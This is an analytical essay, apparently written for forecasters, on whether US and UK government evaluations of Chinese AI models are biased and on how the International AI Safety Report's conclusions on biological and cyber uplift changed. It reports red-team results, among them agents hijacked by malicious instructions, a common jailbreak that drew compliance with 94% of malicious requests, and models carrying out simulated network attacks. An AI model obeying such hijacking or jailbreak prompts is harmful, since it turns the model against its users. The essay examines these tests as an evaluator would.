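Governments have a stake in how their own country's AI models compare with foreign ones, so anyone relying on their findings should allow for bias. CAISI released five reports on Chinese models between January 2025 and August 2026, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an essay by a former State Department official. The administration that oversees CAISI also promotes American AI abroad. National interest could affect such reports at four points.

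| Where bias can enter | What would suggest it |
|---|---|
| Choice of models | A government tests foreign models but not equally capable domestic ones |
| Choice of measures | Testers pick benchmarks after seeing the scores, or use tests that only foreign models can fail |
| Framing | Officials describe a gap more strongly than the numbers support |
| Release | Finished results come out or stay private depending on which country they flatter |

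Bias in release is the hardest to detect, because outsiders can't compare what a government published with what it kept.

### Choice of models

CAISI's focus on China is official policy. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* explains that President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them. The imbalance also has a practical cause, since CAISI needs nobody's permission to test Chinese open-weight models.

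That reason doesn't apply to American open-weight models. CAISI has used one of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss, as a comparison in reports on Chinese models. The White House excluded open-weight models from its voluntary security testing, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

Britain's record had the opposite imbalance. Until 2026, AISI's publications on identifiable models covered only American systems, and Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to get its own assessment, according to Just Security. This was probably because the most capable models were American and AISI had agreements with their makers, rather than because Britain wanted to embarrass American companies. By October 2026, AISI was scoring Chinese and American models side by side in its study of rebuilt biology software, which is a fairer design.

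### CAISI's reports on DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking

The September 2025 report compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, some public and some that it had built privately with universities and federal agencies. NIST listed these results:

- The best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking.
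- One American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance.
- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to obey malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.
- With a common jailbreak, that DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

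In December 2025, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. Kimi scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark, compared with 65.6% for GPT-5 and 36.7% for DeepSeek V3.1. On one set of competition mathematics problems, it scored 93.1%, compared with 91.8% for GPT-5. Its answers matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when it was asked in Chinese and 7% when it was asked in English.

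### DeepSeek V4 and the eight-month lag

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. DeepSeek's own results showed the model performing on par with American models that were about two months old. CAISI (2026) instead found it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI derives such figures by item response theory, a method from school testing that places test-takers and questions on the same scale. If θ is a model's ability and δ is a task's difficulty, then

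P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability (θ) and each task's difficulty (δ) from which models solved which tasks, then converts ability to a rating on which 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. The ratings give equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

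### Criticisms of the methods

Hartford, who develops uncensored open models, called the September 2025 report a "political hit piece" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He objected that outsiders could not verify CAISI's private benchmarks, that CAISI had left out open models such as Llama and Mistral, and that it had tested for Chinese bias but not American bias. He also accused CAISI of conflating the risks of DeepSeek's own app, which sends data to China, with those of a downloaded model, which need not send data anywhere.

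Hartford is wrong on two points. He wrote that CAISI made no comparison with other open models, but one of the four American models it used was gpt-oss, which is open. He also described the cost finding as a price per token, but CAISI compared the cost of reaching similar performance.

His point about political bias is stronger. A test that counts only Chinese Communist Party narratives can measure Chinese propaganda accurately, but it can't detect an American slant of any size, so it can't show that American models are more neutral overall.

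The closest thing to a reply is in CAISI's later reports. For DeepSeek V4, CAISI said it had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it hadn't chosen them for their results. It identified the two non-public benchmarks, whose answers developers can't easily train a model on. It also published its formula and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly.

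CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) offers more evidence of fair treatment. CAISI gave the models a prompt that Z.ai had written for mathematics problems, and the mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without it.

A less obvious weakness of the same assessment is that CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, when it measured capability, and switched them back on when it measured safety. Each choice makes sense on its own, but together they show American models at their best in both respects, and no publicly available version has both the measured capability and the measured safety. The gap between the American and foreign versions that novices can use may therefore be smaller than the gap in the rankings.

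In the safety tests, GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. A hurried resolver could mistake this for evidence of uplift, but CAISI scored whether a model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether its answers were correct. A model could therefore do badly on this test by giving long, confident but useless instructions.

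### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared within a week of the release. The table gives the main results. The American models' ExploitBench average comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

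| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench uses 41 flaws found since 2023 in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model gets a flawed version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Its score is the share of milestones it reaches, from triggering the flawed code up to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. Kimi K3 reached about a third of the milestones but never achieved arbitrary code execution.

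The network test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company with about 20 computers that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Four closed models had done so before, and the best two succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

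The institutes stated several limits:

- The results were preliminary and came from a small set of tests, because Kimi K3's hosting setup restricted what they could run.
- Kimi K3's overall cyber rating rested on ExploitBench alone, so it was less certain than the other models' ratings.
- The simulated network had a deliberate path for the attacker, no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.
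- The closed American models ran without their system-level safeguards.

Ten attempts also leave a lot to chance. A model with a 30% chance of completing the attack on each attempt would have about a 15% chance of succeeding no more than once in ten. But luck can't plausibly explain the gap between 0 and 20 tasks on ExploitBench.

Irregular, a private tester, ranked the two Chinese models in the same order. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes Kimi K3 as a meaningful improvement over GLM-5.2, which had solved none of the challenges in one set. Kimi K3 had no verified successes on Irregular's hardest set.

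### How far behind the Chinese models are

If CAISI exaggerated the American lead, its estimates of the lag should be larger than those of a foreign institute that tested the same models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* allows this check for DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2. AISI ran each model on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated networks including "The Last Ones". It then found the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between the two releases. The table compares AISI's estimates with CAISI's.

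| | AISI, short hacking tasks | AISI, "The Last Ones" | CAISI, cyber only | CAISI, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months | More than 7 months | No separate lag | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 4 months | Just under 7 months | 4 months | 6 months |

The two institutes agree on GLM-5.2's cyber ability, since both matched it with Opus 4.6 from February 2026. CAISI's overall figure is larger because it includes other subjects.

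The apparent disagreement over DeepSeek V4 also comes mostly from what the institutes measured. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag covers five domains, while AISI tested only cyber. AISI's headline range of four to seven months also slightly understates the lag. On "The Last Ones", DeepSeek V4 did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a frontier cyber model even when it was new. On the short tasks, Clark, in *Import AI 465*, placed DeepSeek V4 between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. A match with GPT-5 would imply a lag of eight months, the same as CAISI's figure. Clark co-founded Anthropic and so has an interest in the comparison, but the two governments' results give no sign that CAISI inflated the lag.

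A model can be only a few months behind and still be much less capable. CAISI put GLM-5.2 four months behind on cyber, but the model scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had appeared two months earlier. Closed models had improved sharply in April, and AISI cautioned that its result didn't predict whether open models would do the same.

A question on whether a Chinese model is "less than six months behind" would therefore need to specify the test. For GLM-5.2, the answer is YES on AISI's short tasks and on CAISI's cyber rating, and NO on "The Last Ones". On CAISI's overall rating, the answer would depend on the exact release dates.

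### Framing

National interest shows most clearly in how officials described CAISI's September 2025 comparison of DeepSeek with American models. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had found that DeepSeek trailed, but a benchmark can't establish that relying on foreign AI is shortsighted. Lutnick's department was also responsible for promoting the American models. A resolver should rely only on CAISI's measurements.

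CAISI's own wording is closer to its data, though not always neutral. It called Kimi K2 Thinking "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. The models tied at 40% on one of the two cyber benchmarks, but Kimi scored almost 14 percentage points higher on the other, CVE-Bench, a difference many readers would call substantial.

Later reports include findings favorable to the Chinese companies. DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly available hijacking attack that CAISI tried. An agency that only wanted to discredit Chinese models would have had little reason to publish either result.

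Even without bias, the choice of comparison model can greatly change how expensive a model looks. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap model, and found that DeepSeek V4 cost between 53% less and 41% more. AISI compared DeepSeek V4 with Opus 4.5, which had similar results on short hacking tasks, and estimated that a long network test cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 and about $85 with Opus 4.5. Both comparisons are reasonable, but a politician could cite whichever one suited their argument.

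Journalists can also frame the same assessment differently without writing a false headline. The Decoder reported in its headline that Kimi K3 trailed "by a wide margin", while TechInformed focused on the model's one success in ten with the headline *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

Politicians want these reports partly for commercial reasons. When Senator Budd objected to the halt on publication, he praised CAISI's work for helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a November report that Chinese models may behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". That could be true, but a clean test result couldn't refute it, so it would be a poor basis for resolving a forecasting question.

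### Release

According to a Just Security article, CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the results then "languished internally for months" because the Commerce Department's leaders were indecisive. The article's author saw this happen while leading AI diplomacy at the State Department. He favours restricting Chinese AI but has no obvious motive to invent a delay by his own government. CAISI included R1 in its report that September. A question on whether CAISI would publish an evaluation of R1 by June would have resolved NO, although the testing had been finished for months.

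Simple bias would not explain that delay, because the results made a Chinese model look weak. AISI also delayed publishing similar results. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, but didn't publish the figure until July 2026.

The halt on CAISI's model reviews, reported in June 2026, was incomplete. CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). The Kimi K3 assessment followed six days later. CAISI also published results on American models after June, including scores for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but only as comparisons in a report on a Chinese model. In November, the Associated Press described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research, so it is unlikely that full reports on American models followed.

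This pattern can mislead anyone who counts official findings. Suppose five American and five Chinese models give novices uplift, and CAISI detects it in all ten. If CAISI publishes 80% of its findings on Chinese models and 10% of those on American models, it will publish an average of 4 findings on Chinese models and 0.5 on American ones. About 89% of the published findings would then concern Chinese models, even though only half of the models that give uplift are Chinese.

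CAISI also seems to have stopped releasing results on Chinese censorship. It measured censorship in its September and December 2025 reports, but the GLM-5.2 assessment has no section on it. A wish to make Chinese models look bad would not explain the omission. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick in August whether CAISI would test future models for propaganda.

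Future reports may be harder to trust. Michael Kratsios, one of the two White House officials to whom CAISI's staff would report, has publicly accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. If he supervises the next test of a Moonshot model, he will have a personal stake in the result.

### Chinese evaluators

Government-backed Chinese institutions also test models from both countries. The Shanghai AI Laboratory did so in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a July 2025 technical report covering seven kinds of risk, including cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. The laboratory sorted models into green, yellow and red zones and placed none in the red. For biology and chemistry, it couldn't rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone, where developers should add safeguards.

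The laboratory's national interest is opposed to CAISI's, so a finding they agreed on would be unusually persuasive. But its zones don't translate into CAISI's ratings or AISI's estimates in months, and a yellow rating given only because testers couldn't rule it out is not a finding of uplift. Joint tests by Western governments can't provide the same kind of agreement. Two governments put their names to the Kimi K3 assessment, but they are allies and produced one shared set of results.

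### Rankings and results that others can rerun

Rankings are the most exposed to bias, because a tester can change them through the choice of benchmarks without altering any score. In CAISI's results, for example, Opus 4.6 has a simple average of 76.9% over all nine benchmarks, and DeepSeek V4 has 72.1%. Without the three on which DeepSeek V4 trailed most (hacking challenges, abstract puzzles and moving software between programming languages), Opus 4.6 averages 87.2% and DeepSeek V4 87.8%, so the order reverses. CAISI had good reason to include those three, since most of the others are too easy to separate the models. But outsiders can't rerun two of the three, because the tasks aren't public.

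Developers' rankings deserve at least as much suspicion. In August 2026 Z.ai said its new GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a major cyber benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). Earlier, CAISI had tested DeepSeek's V4 and found it considerably weaker than DeepSeek claimed.

Results on particular tasks that others can repeat are the least exposed to bias. ExploitBench and Kimi K3's weights are both public, so a Chinese university could check whether the model fails to achieve code execution on all 41 tasks. The American models' results are harder to check because those models are closed and outsiders can't get them with their safeguards switched off. A resolver can therefore put more trust in Kimi K3's score of 32% than in the claim that it is far behind the American models.

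Even a repeatable score will vary a little. GLM-5.2 got 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment and 24.4% in the joint one, and the two reports were published six days apart. A question on whether CAISI would report a score of at least 23% for GLM-5.2 could have resolved either way, depending on which report was used.

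## How the International AI Safety Report reaches and changes its conclusions

Unlike AISI and CAISI, which run their own tests, the International AI Safety Report ("the Report" below) summarises what others have published. No single laboratory or government controls that evidence, which makes the Report attractive to question writers. But a claim in it may rest only on an AI company's test of its own model, and a resolver has to follow the citations to find out.

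### Editions and member countries

The project began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The British government led 28 countries and the EU in launching it, according to a paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2024). The UN's climate panel inspired the project, according to *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) from Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries for policymakers line by line, whereas the Report's writers have full discretion over its content.

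Bengio has chaired every edition. Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) was an interim version, and Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) was the first full edition. AI was moving too quickly for a yearly publication, so two shorter "Key Updates" followed. The first, Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), covered capabilities and risks, and the second, Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* (2025), covered safeguards. PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) gives the exact dates of both updates. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) is the second full edition.

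| Publication | Date | Countries on the expert panel | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 30 | Yes |
| First edition | 29 January 2025 | 30 | Yes |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | 30 | Countries not listed |
| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | 30 | Countries not listed |
| Second edition | 3 February 2026 | 29 | No |

Saif Khan, a Commerce Department official, represented the United States on the first two panels. The 2026 list has the same countries as the 2025 list, including China, except the United States. Bengio has said the US government commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. It is unclear whether officials objected to the content or were simply withdrawing from international agreements. A question that describes the Report as US-backed was accurate in 2025 but is now wrong.

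### Drafting, review and cut-off dates

Bengio and colleagues describe the procedure for the 2026 edition, which has four stages.

1. A team of more than 30 writers produces the drafts, under Bengio, two lead writers and the chapter leads.
2. Outside specialists review the early drafts.
3. A combined draft goes to the expert panel, to a group of senior researchers, and to companies and civil society organisations.
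4. The writers and Bengio consider the comments and make the changes they think appropriate.

Governments nominate the panel's members, but the panel gives only technical feedback and cannot veto any of the text. Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the Report. According to a disclaimer, it doesn't necessarily represent the views of Bengio, any other contributor or any supporting government. A resolver therefore shouldn't use the Report to settle what a particular government, or even Bengio, believes about uplift.

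The British government commissioned the Report and owns the copyright, but Bengio wrote in his foreword to the first edition that the government had agreed to give the scientists complete independence. AISI hosts the secretariat, which provides operational support, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Nine of the 14 people in the 2026 secretariat worked for AISI and the other five for Mila. These ties make the Report easy to mistake for a government document, and Ali, in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, called the first edition a "U.K. government report". If a question requires a finding by "the UK government", the Report shouldn't count, but a hurried resolver might accept it.

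Work on the first edition stopped on 5 December 2024, almost eight weeks before publication. In the meantime, OpenAI announced much better test results for its o3 model. Bengio added a "Chair's note" in his own name, telling readers to keep in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the experts assessed the risks. The answer to a question that resolves on "the Report" could therefore depend on whether such a note counts as part of it.

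The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025. That cut-off excluded the two studies most relevant to biological uplift. In December, AISI published its study of written protocols, in which AI greatly improved novices' results. The results of Active Site's laboratory trial, which found no significant gain on the core tasks, came out in 2026. A question that has a deadline at the end of 2026 and resolves on the February edition will therefore be answered with evidence that is at least 13 months old.

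### Conclusions on biological weapons

The table gives the most important phrase on biological weapons from each publication since January 2025.

| Edition | Phrase | Where it appears | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | "their practical utility for novices remains uncertain" | Section 2.1.4 | OpenAI's tests of o1 |
| October 2025 | "could soon assist users to develop biological weapons" | "Biological risk" | Companies' safety tests and a virology test |
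| November 2025 | "internal pre-deployment testing could not rule out the possibility" | Introduction | The October update |
| February 2026 | "unable to exclude the possibility that they could meaningfully assist novices" | Section 2.1.4 | Tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |

Most of the concern in the first edition comes from a new model, OpenAI's o1. When the interim report came out, laboratory plans written by LLMs were not significantly better than plans people had assembled from the internet. OpenAI then found that o1's laboratory instructions beat those written by people with PhDs in 80% of comparisons, up from 55% for GPT-4. Accuracy on questions about releasing a biological weapon rose from 15% for GPT-4o to 80% for o1. The effect on novices could still fairly be called uncertain, because OpenAI hadn't assessed whether o1 was useful to them, and nobody had published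 a test of how well novices do laboratory work with an LLM's instructions.

By October 2025, a new study had found that language models could troubleshoot virology protocols better than 94% of the experts tested, and three companies had released models with extra safeguards. Bengio and colleagues still called the evidence "limited and contested". The October update's phrase "could soon assist" refers to users in general, so the update is more alarming about AI than the first edition but less specific about novices.

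The November update reworded an October claim without new biological evidence. Citing the October update, Bengio and colleagues wrote that three developers had strengthened their safeguards because their tests could not rule out misuse. In October, they had given that reason only for Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind had acted because its model contained enough information about CBRN weapons to count as an early warning sign. The November wording omits this positive, though preliminary, finding.

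In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues mentioned novices again, this time citing an Anthropic experiment that compared people with and without AI. Participants attempted harmless stand-ins for the steps of acquiring a biological weapon, and those who used models without the relevant safeguards did much better than those with only the internet. This is apparently the trial that measured a 2.53-fold uplift from Claude Opus 4. Earlier studies had found small effects or none, generally without statistical significance. Bengio and colleagues noted that those studies were small and soon out of date, and that their participants may have been unrepresentative. They called the overall evidence of real-world uplift "mixed".

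Between January 2025 and February 2026, the evidence changed from comparisons of AI-written plans with experts' plans to measurements of how much AI helps people. The best-known sentence of the 2026 edition describes only what some companies could not rule out, so it doesn't show this change.

### Conclusions on cyber attacks

The Report's cyber conclusions rest on a different kind of evidence, because investigators can observe real attacks.

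| Edition | Phrase | Where it appears | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | "growing but currently limited risks" | Section 2.1.3 | Hacking tests and company reports on state-backed groups |
| October 2025 | "performance in test environments is translating into real-world impacts" | "Cyber offence and defence" | Company reports on misuse, and Europol |
| February 2026 | "criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers actively use AI" | Section 2.1.3 | Company and security-industry reports on attacks |

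The January 2025 edition described attackers as only "beginning" to use AI. State-sponsored groups were reportedly using it to translate technical papers, study known flaws and fix scripts, but no published system had broken into a real network on its own. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. The February 2026 edition described the evidence of use in real attacks as "strong".

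An attacker who uses AI might have done equally well without it, so use alone doesn't prove uplift. In the February edition, the writers could not tell whether AI had increased the overall scale or severity of attacks, because a rise in recorded attacks may also come from better detection. In cases of data theft and ransomware, they judged AI's contribution to be limited and probably secondary to other causes, but added that some attackers would be unlikely to launch their attacks without it. They also wrote that criminal marketplaces sell AI tools that lower the skill needed for an attack.

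A question on whether the Report describes AI as making cyber attacks easier for less skilled people should therefore resolve YES on the 2026 edition. A question on whether it finds that AI has made attacks more frequent should resolve NO. A question on whether AI favours attackers over defenders should also resolve NO, because the Report left that open in January 2025, October 2025 and February 2026.

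One claim is stronger in the summary of the 2026 edition than in the chapter. According to the summary, an AI agent in a competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software". According to the chapter, the organisers had planted those flaws, and the October update calls them "synthetic". Finding planted flaws is still impressive, but a resolver who read only the summary could think the agent had found most naturally occurring flaws.

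Parts of the cyber chapter soon went out of date. The Report judged that AI couldn't reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks, but within months AISI had seen two models complete a simulated attack of that kind from start to finish. A question that resolved in the summer of 2026 would have reflected this result if it relied on AISI's posts instead of the Report.

### One question, four answers

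Suppose a forecasting question is, "Does the Report state that AI gives novices meaningful help in making biological weapons?" A strict resolver would require the writers themselves to assert that novices get real, meaningful help, while a loose resolver would accept a passage that implies it.

| Edition | Strict reading | Loose reading | Best passage for YES |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | NO | YES | AI amplifies the risks by "helping novices" create or access known weapons |
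| October 2025 | NO | YES, narrowly | AI is "uplifting" biological threats |
| November 2025 | NO | NO | The statement on biological weapons doesn't mention novices |
| February 2026 | NO | YES | AI can give "substantially more weapons development assistance than the internet alone" |

The January 2025 edition is the hardest to interpret because two passages in the same section support opposite answers to the forecasting question. The strict reading seems better, because the sentence calling AI's practical utility for novices uncertain answers the question almost directly, while "helping novices" describes a general tendency that the evidence "suggests".

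In October, the two readings differ because the text changes tense. The box of main points describes AI as already "uplifting" biological threats, but the section below it says AI "could soon" help. A loose resolver would also have to rely on a later sentence, which says that advice on laboratory problems could assist both experts and novices.

The February 2026 edition comes closest to supporting a strict YES. Its best-known sentence contains the words "meaningfully" and "novices", but it describes only what companies couldn't exclude and doesn't claim that AI actually helps novices. The passage in the table is much stronger because it gives the report's own assessment. The edition also says that AI lets novices find and understand relevant information faster than internet searches do. But it says only that the studies "suggest" the extra assistance, and that larger ones were needed to confirm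 it. Faster access to information is also far from making a weapon. NO remains the better answer, but a resolver could reasonably defend YES.

The meaning of "novice" is another difficulty. In the first edition, the term typically covers anyone with a bachelor's degree or less in a relevant subject, so a biology graduate could qualify. The writers complained that some of the studies they relied on didn't define it.

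Under a strict reading, the report's answer did not change in the year between the two full editions, although the models and the evidence changed a great deal. Under a loose reading, the January 2025 edition had already settled the question. A forecaster who knows exactly what the February edition says, and thinks there is a 30% chance that the resolver will read it loosely, should forecast 30%, because the resolver's reading is the only remaining uncertainty.

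### Shared evidence behind separate authorities

In the October update, an asterisk marks each source that an AI company published and each preprint with at least half its authors at for-profit AI companies. Bengio and colleagues cited five sources on how AI could help someone make a biological weapon, such as by giving instructions for obtaining pathogens. All five have an asterisk, as do all five sources in the 2026 edition for the statement that developers couldn't rule out helping novices. The 2026 chart of AI's progress on weapons-related biology tests also uses data from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

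The 2026 report depends on developers' tests, as did the first edition, in which OpenAI's tests of o1 were central. This doesn't make the conclusions wrong. Companies have a commercial reason to play down danger, and extra safeguards cost them money and annoy some customers, so their warnings deserve some weight. But outsiders can't easily check the tests. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also reviewed the 2026 draft, so they could comment on how the writers described their results, though the writers were free to ignore those comments.

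The Report is linked to AISI through its evidence as well as its secretariat. The October update cites six sources for the claim that AI systems can find software flaws and compete with top human hacking teams, and one of them is AISI's own evaluation. If a question required both AISI and the Report to find that AI is good at hacking, that evaluation could help satisfy both conditions.

This overlap is likely to grow in biology. AISI's protocol study came too late for the 2026 edition, but the next edition will probably cite it. A question that required both authorities to report biological uplift could then resolve YES because of a single experiment.

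Counting the same evidence twice makes a forecaster too confident. The imaginary cautious institute from earlier is ten times as likely to make its statement if uplift exists as if it doesn't (30% against 3%). A forecaster who starts at 60% has odds of 1.5 to 1 in favour of uplift, and the statement raises them to 15 to 1, or about 94%. If a second authority with the same probabilities independently makes the same statement, the odds rise to 150 to 1, or 99.3%. But if the second authority only repeats the first one's finding, the odds should stay at 15 to 1. A forecaster who counts the repetition as new evidence will put the chance of error at 0.7% when it is about 6%.

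AISI and the Report also depend on some of the same companies. AISI needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and the Report's writers need published results. If a company withholds a model and keeps its own tests private, both may have nothing to report, and naming both in a question then does little to prevent a missed YES.

Adding the UN's new scientific panel on AI would help less than it seems to, because the panel shares a chair with the Report and draws on much of the same published research. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and Bengio is one of its two chairs, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Its work informed a meeting of all 193 UN member states, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, so its audience is much wider than the Report's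 29 countries. In the press release, Bengio said that science "cannot guarantee" that AI won't cause catastrophic harm, including through malicious users. A resolver shouldn't treat this as the panel's finding of uplift, because it is one chair's comment on what scientists can't exclude.

### Criticisms of scope and caution

Some critics think the Report relies too heavily on technical evidence. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) objects that the first edition deals mainly with technical ways of reducing risk, which aren't designed to account for the setting in which people use AI. It cites the Report's own admission that tests often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world. The objection matters for uplift because a test can show that a model's instructions are correct, but not whether a novice could buy the equipment, avoid notice and keep going after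 several failures.

The second edition partly addresses this criticism, whether or not that was the intent. The first edition's chapter on managing risk was called "Technical approaches to risk management". The 2026 edition drops "technical" from the title and adds sections on institutional problems and on society's ability to withstand harm. The section on biological weapons also lists obstacles outside the model, such as obtaining regulated materials, but its main new evidence still comes from companies' tests of their models.

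The Report describes risks at length and leaves out most of AI's benefits, so readers can also complain that it is one-sided. Bengio answered in the first edition that the benefits are vast but outside its scope, and that policymakers need to weigh both benefits and risks. The writers narrowed the second edition further, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems. They said this would complement the UN panel's broader work.

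The Report defends its cautious tone, and its attention to unproven risks, with what it calls the "evidence dilemma". If governments act on weak evidence, they may adopt useless or harmful rules, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may act too late. The dilemma is a good reason to tell ministers that companies couldn't rule out a danger. It is less helpful to forecasters, who need to know whether the danger is real. It also means that the Report will often draw attention to a risk years before anyone can establish how large it is.

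Disagreement among the contributors is hard to trace. The interim report had a section called "Differing views". Neither full edition lists such a section in its contents, although in the first the experts acknowledged that they still disagreed on several questions, minor and major. A resolver who reads the 2026 statement on novices therefore can't tell whether any of the panel's members objected to it.

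## Convening an expert panel to resolve a question

A question writer who doesn't want to wait for AISI, CAISI or Bengio's writers to make a clear statement can convene a panel of experts and ask it directly. Such a panel has one question and a deadline, so it is much less likely to leave the question unanswered. Most expert panels, by contrast, answer whatever their sponsor asked, and a resolver has to work out afterwards whether any of their conclusions fits the forecasting question. The advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report works this way, as did the National Academies committee for *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025).

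### The National Academies committee

The US Department of Defense sponsored the study, as Biden's October 2023 order required, and helped to define its scope. The committee's 12 members assessed "AI-enabled biological tools", meaning software trained on biological data such as protein structures and DNA sequences. They reached a separate conclusion on each of three harmful uses:

- Available tools could design toxins and other simple molecules, though the threat would probably be local and not epidemic.
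- Some tools might be able to model particular features linked to a pathogen's virulence, but scarce data and the complexity of biology limited them.
- No available tool could design a new virus, and the committee knew of no dataset suitable for training one.

The committee added that these tools don't necessarily make it easier to produce a design physically.

According to the National Academies, the study did not cover general chatbots, and the committee saw no classified information and did not intend a threat assessment. The study therefore can't settle whether ChatGPT helps a novice grow a virus. A resolver who searched it for "uplift" would still find the committee's statement that the largest "capability uplift" is in the early stages of biological design. That phrase refers to what the tools add to design work, and the committee did not compare people with and without them.

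The conclusion about viruses went out of date first, because researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used AI to design phages (viruses that infect bacteria). The AI models generated nearly 300 designs, of which 16 worked, according to Kovac's *AI just created a virus not found in nature*. The committee had the right expertise, since one of the researchers, Brian Hie, had been its consultant on AI models, but it had described the tools of early 2025, which later improved.

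Whether the phages contradict the committee's conclusion depends on the wording. *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025), the Academies' news release, uses both "completely new virus" and "novel virus". The researchers used a known phage as their template, which counts against "completely new", but the resulting viruses don't occur in nature, so they are surely "novel". The committee had also proposed that officials assess the risk of bioweapons if a model could "predictably" generate a new virus able to replicate. It is unclear whether a success rate of about 5% is predictable enough. The researchers deliberately excluded viruses that infect humans from the training data, so the phages provide little evidence about the pandemic viruses that most concerned the committee.

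The study came out in March 2025, over 16 months after the order that called for it. A panel that has to resolve a question by a deadline needs a much smaller task.

### Majority votes and shared errors

Suppose a panel of five votes on whether AI gives novices uplift, and each member has a 70% chance of being right. If they err independently, the chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

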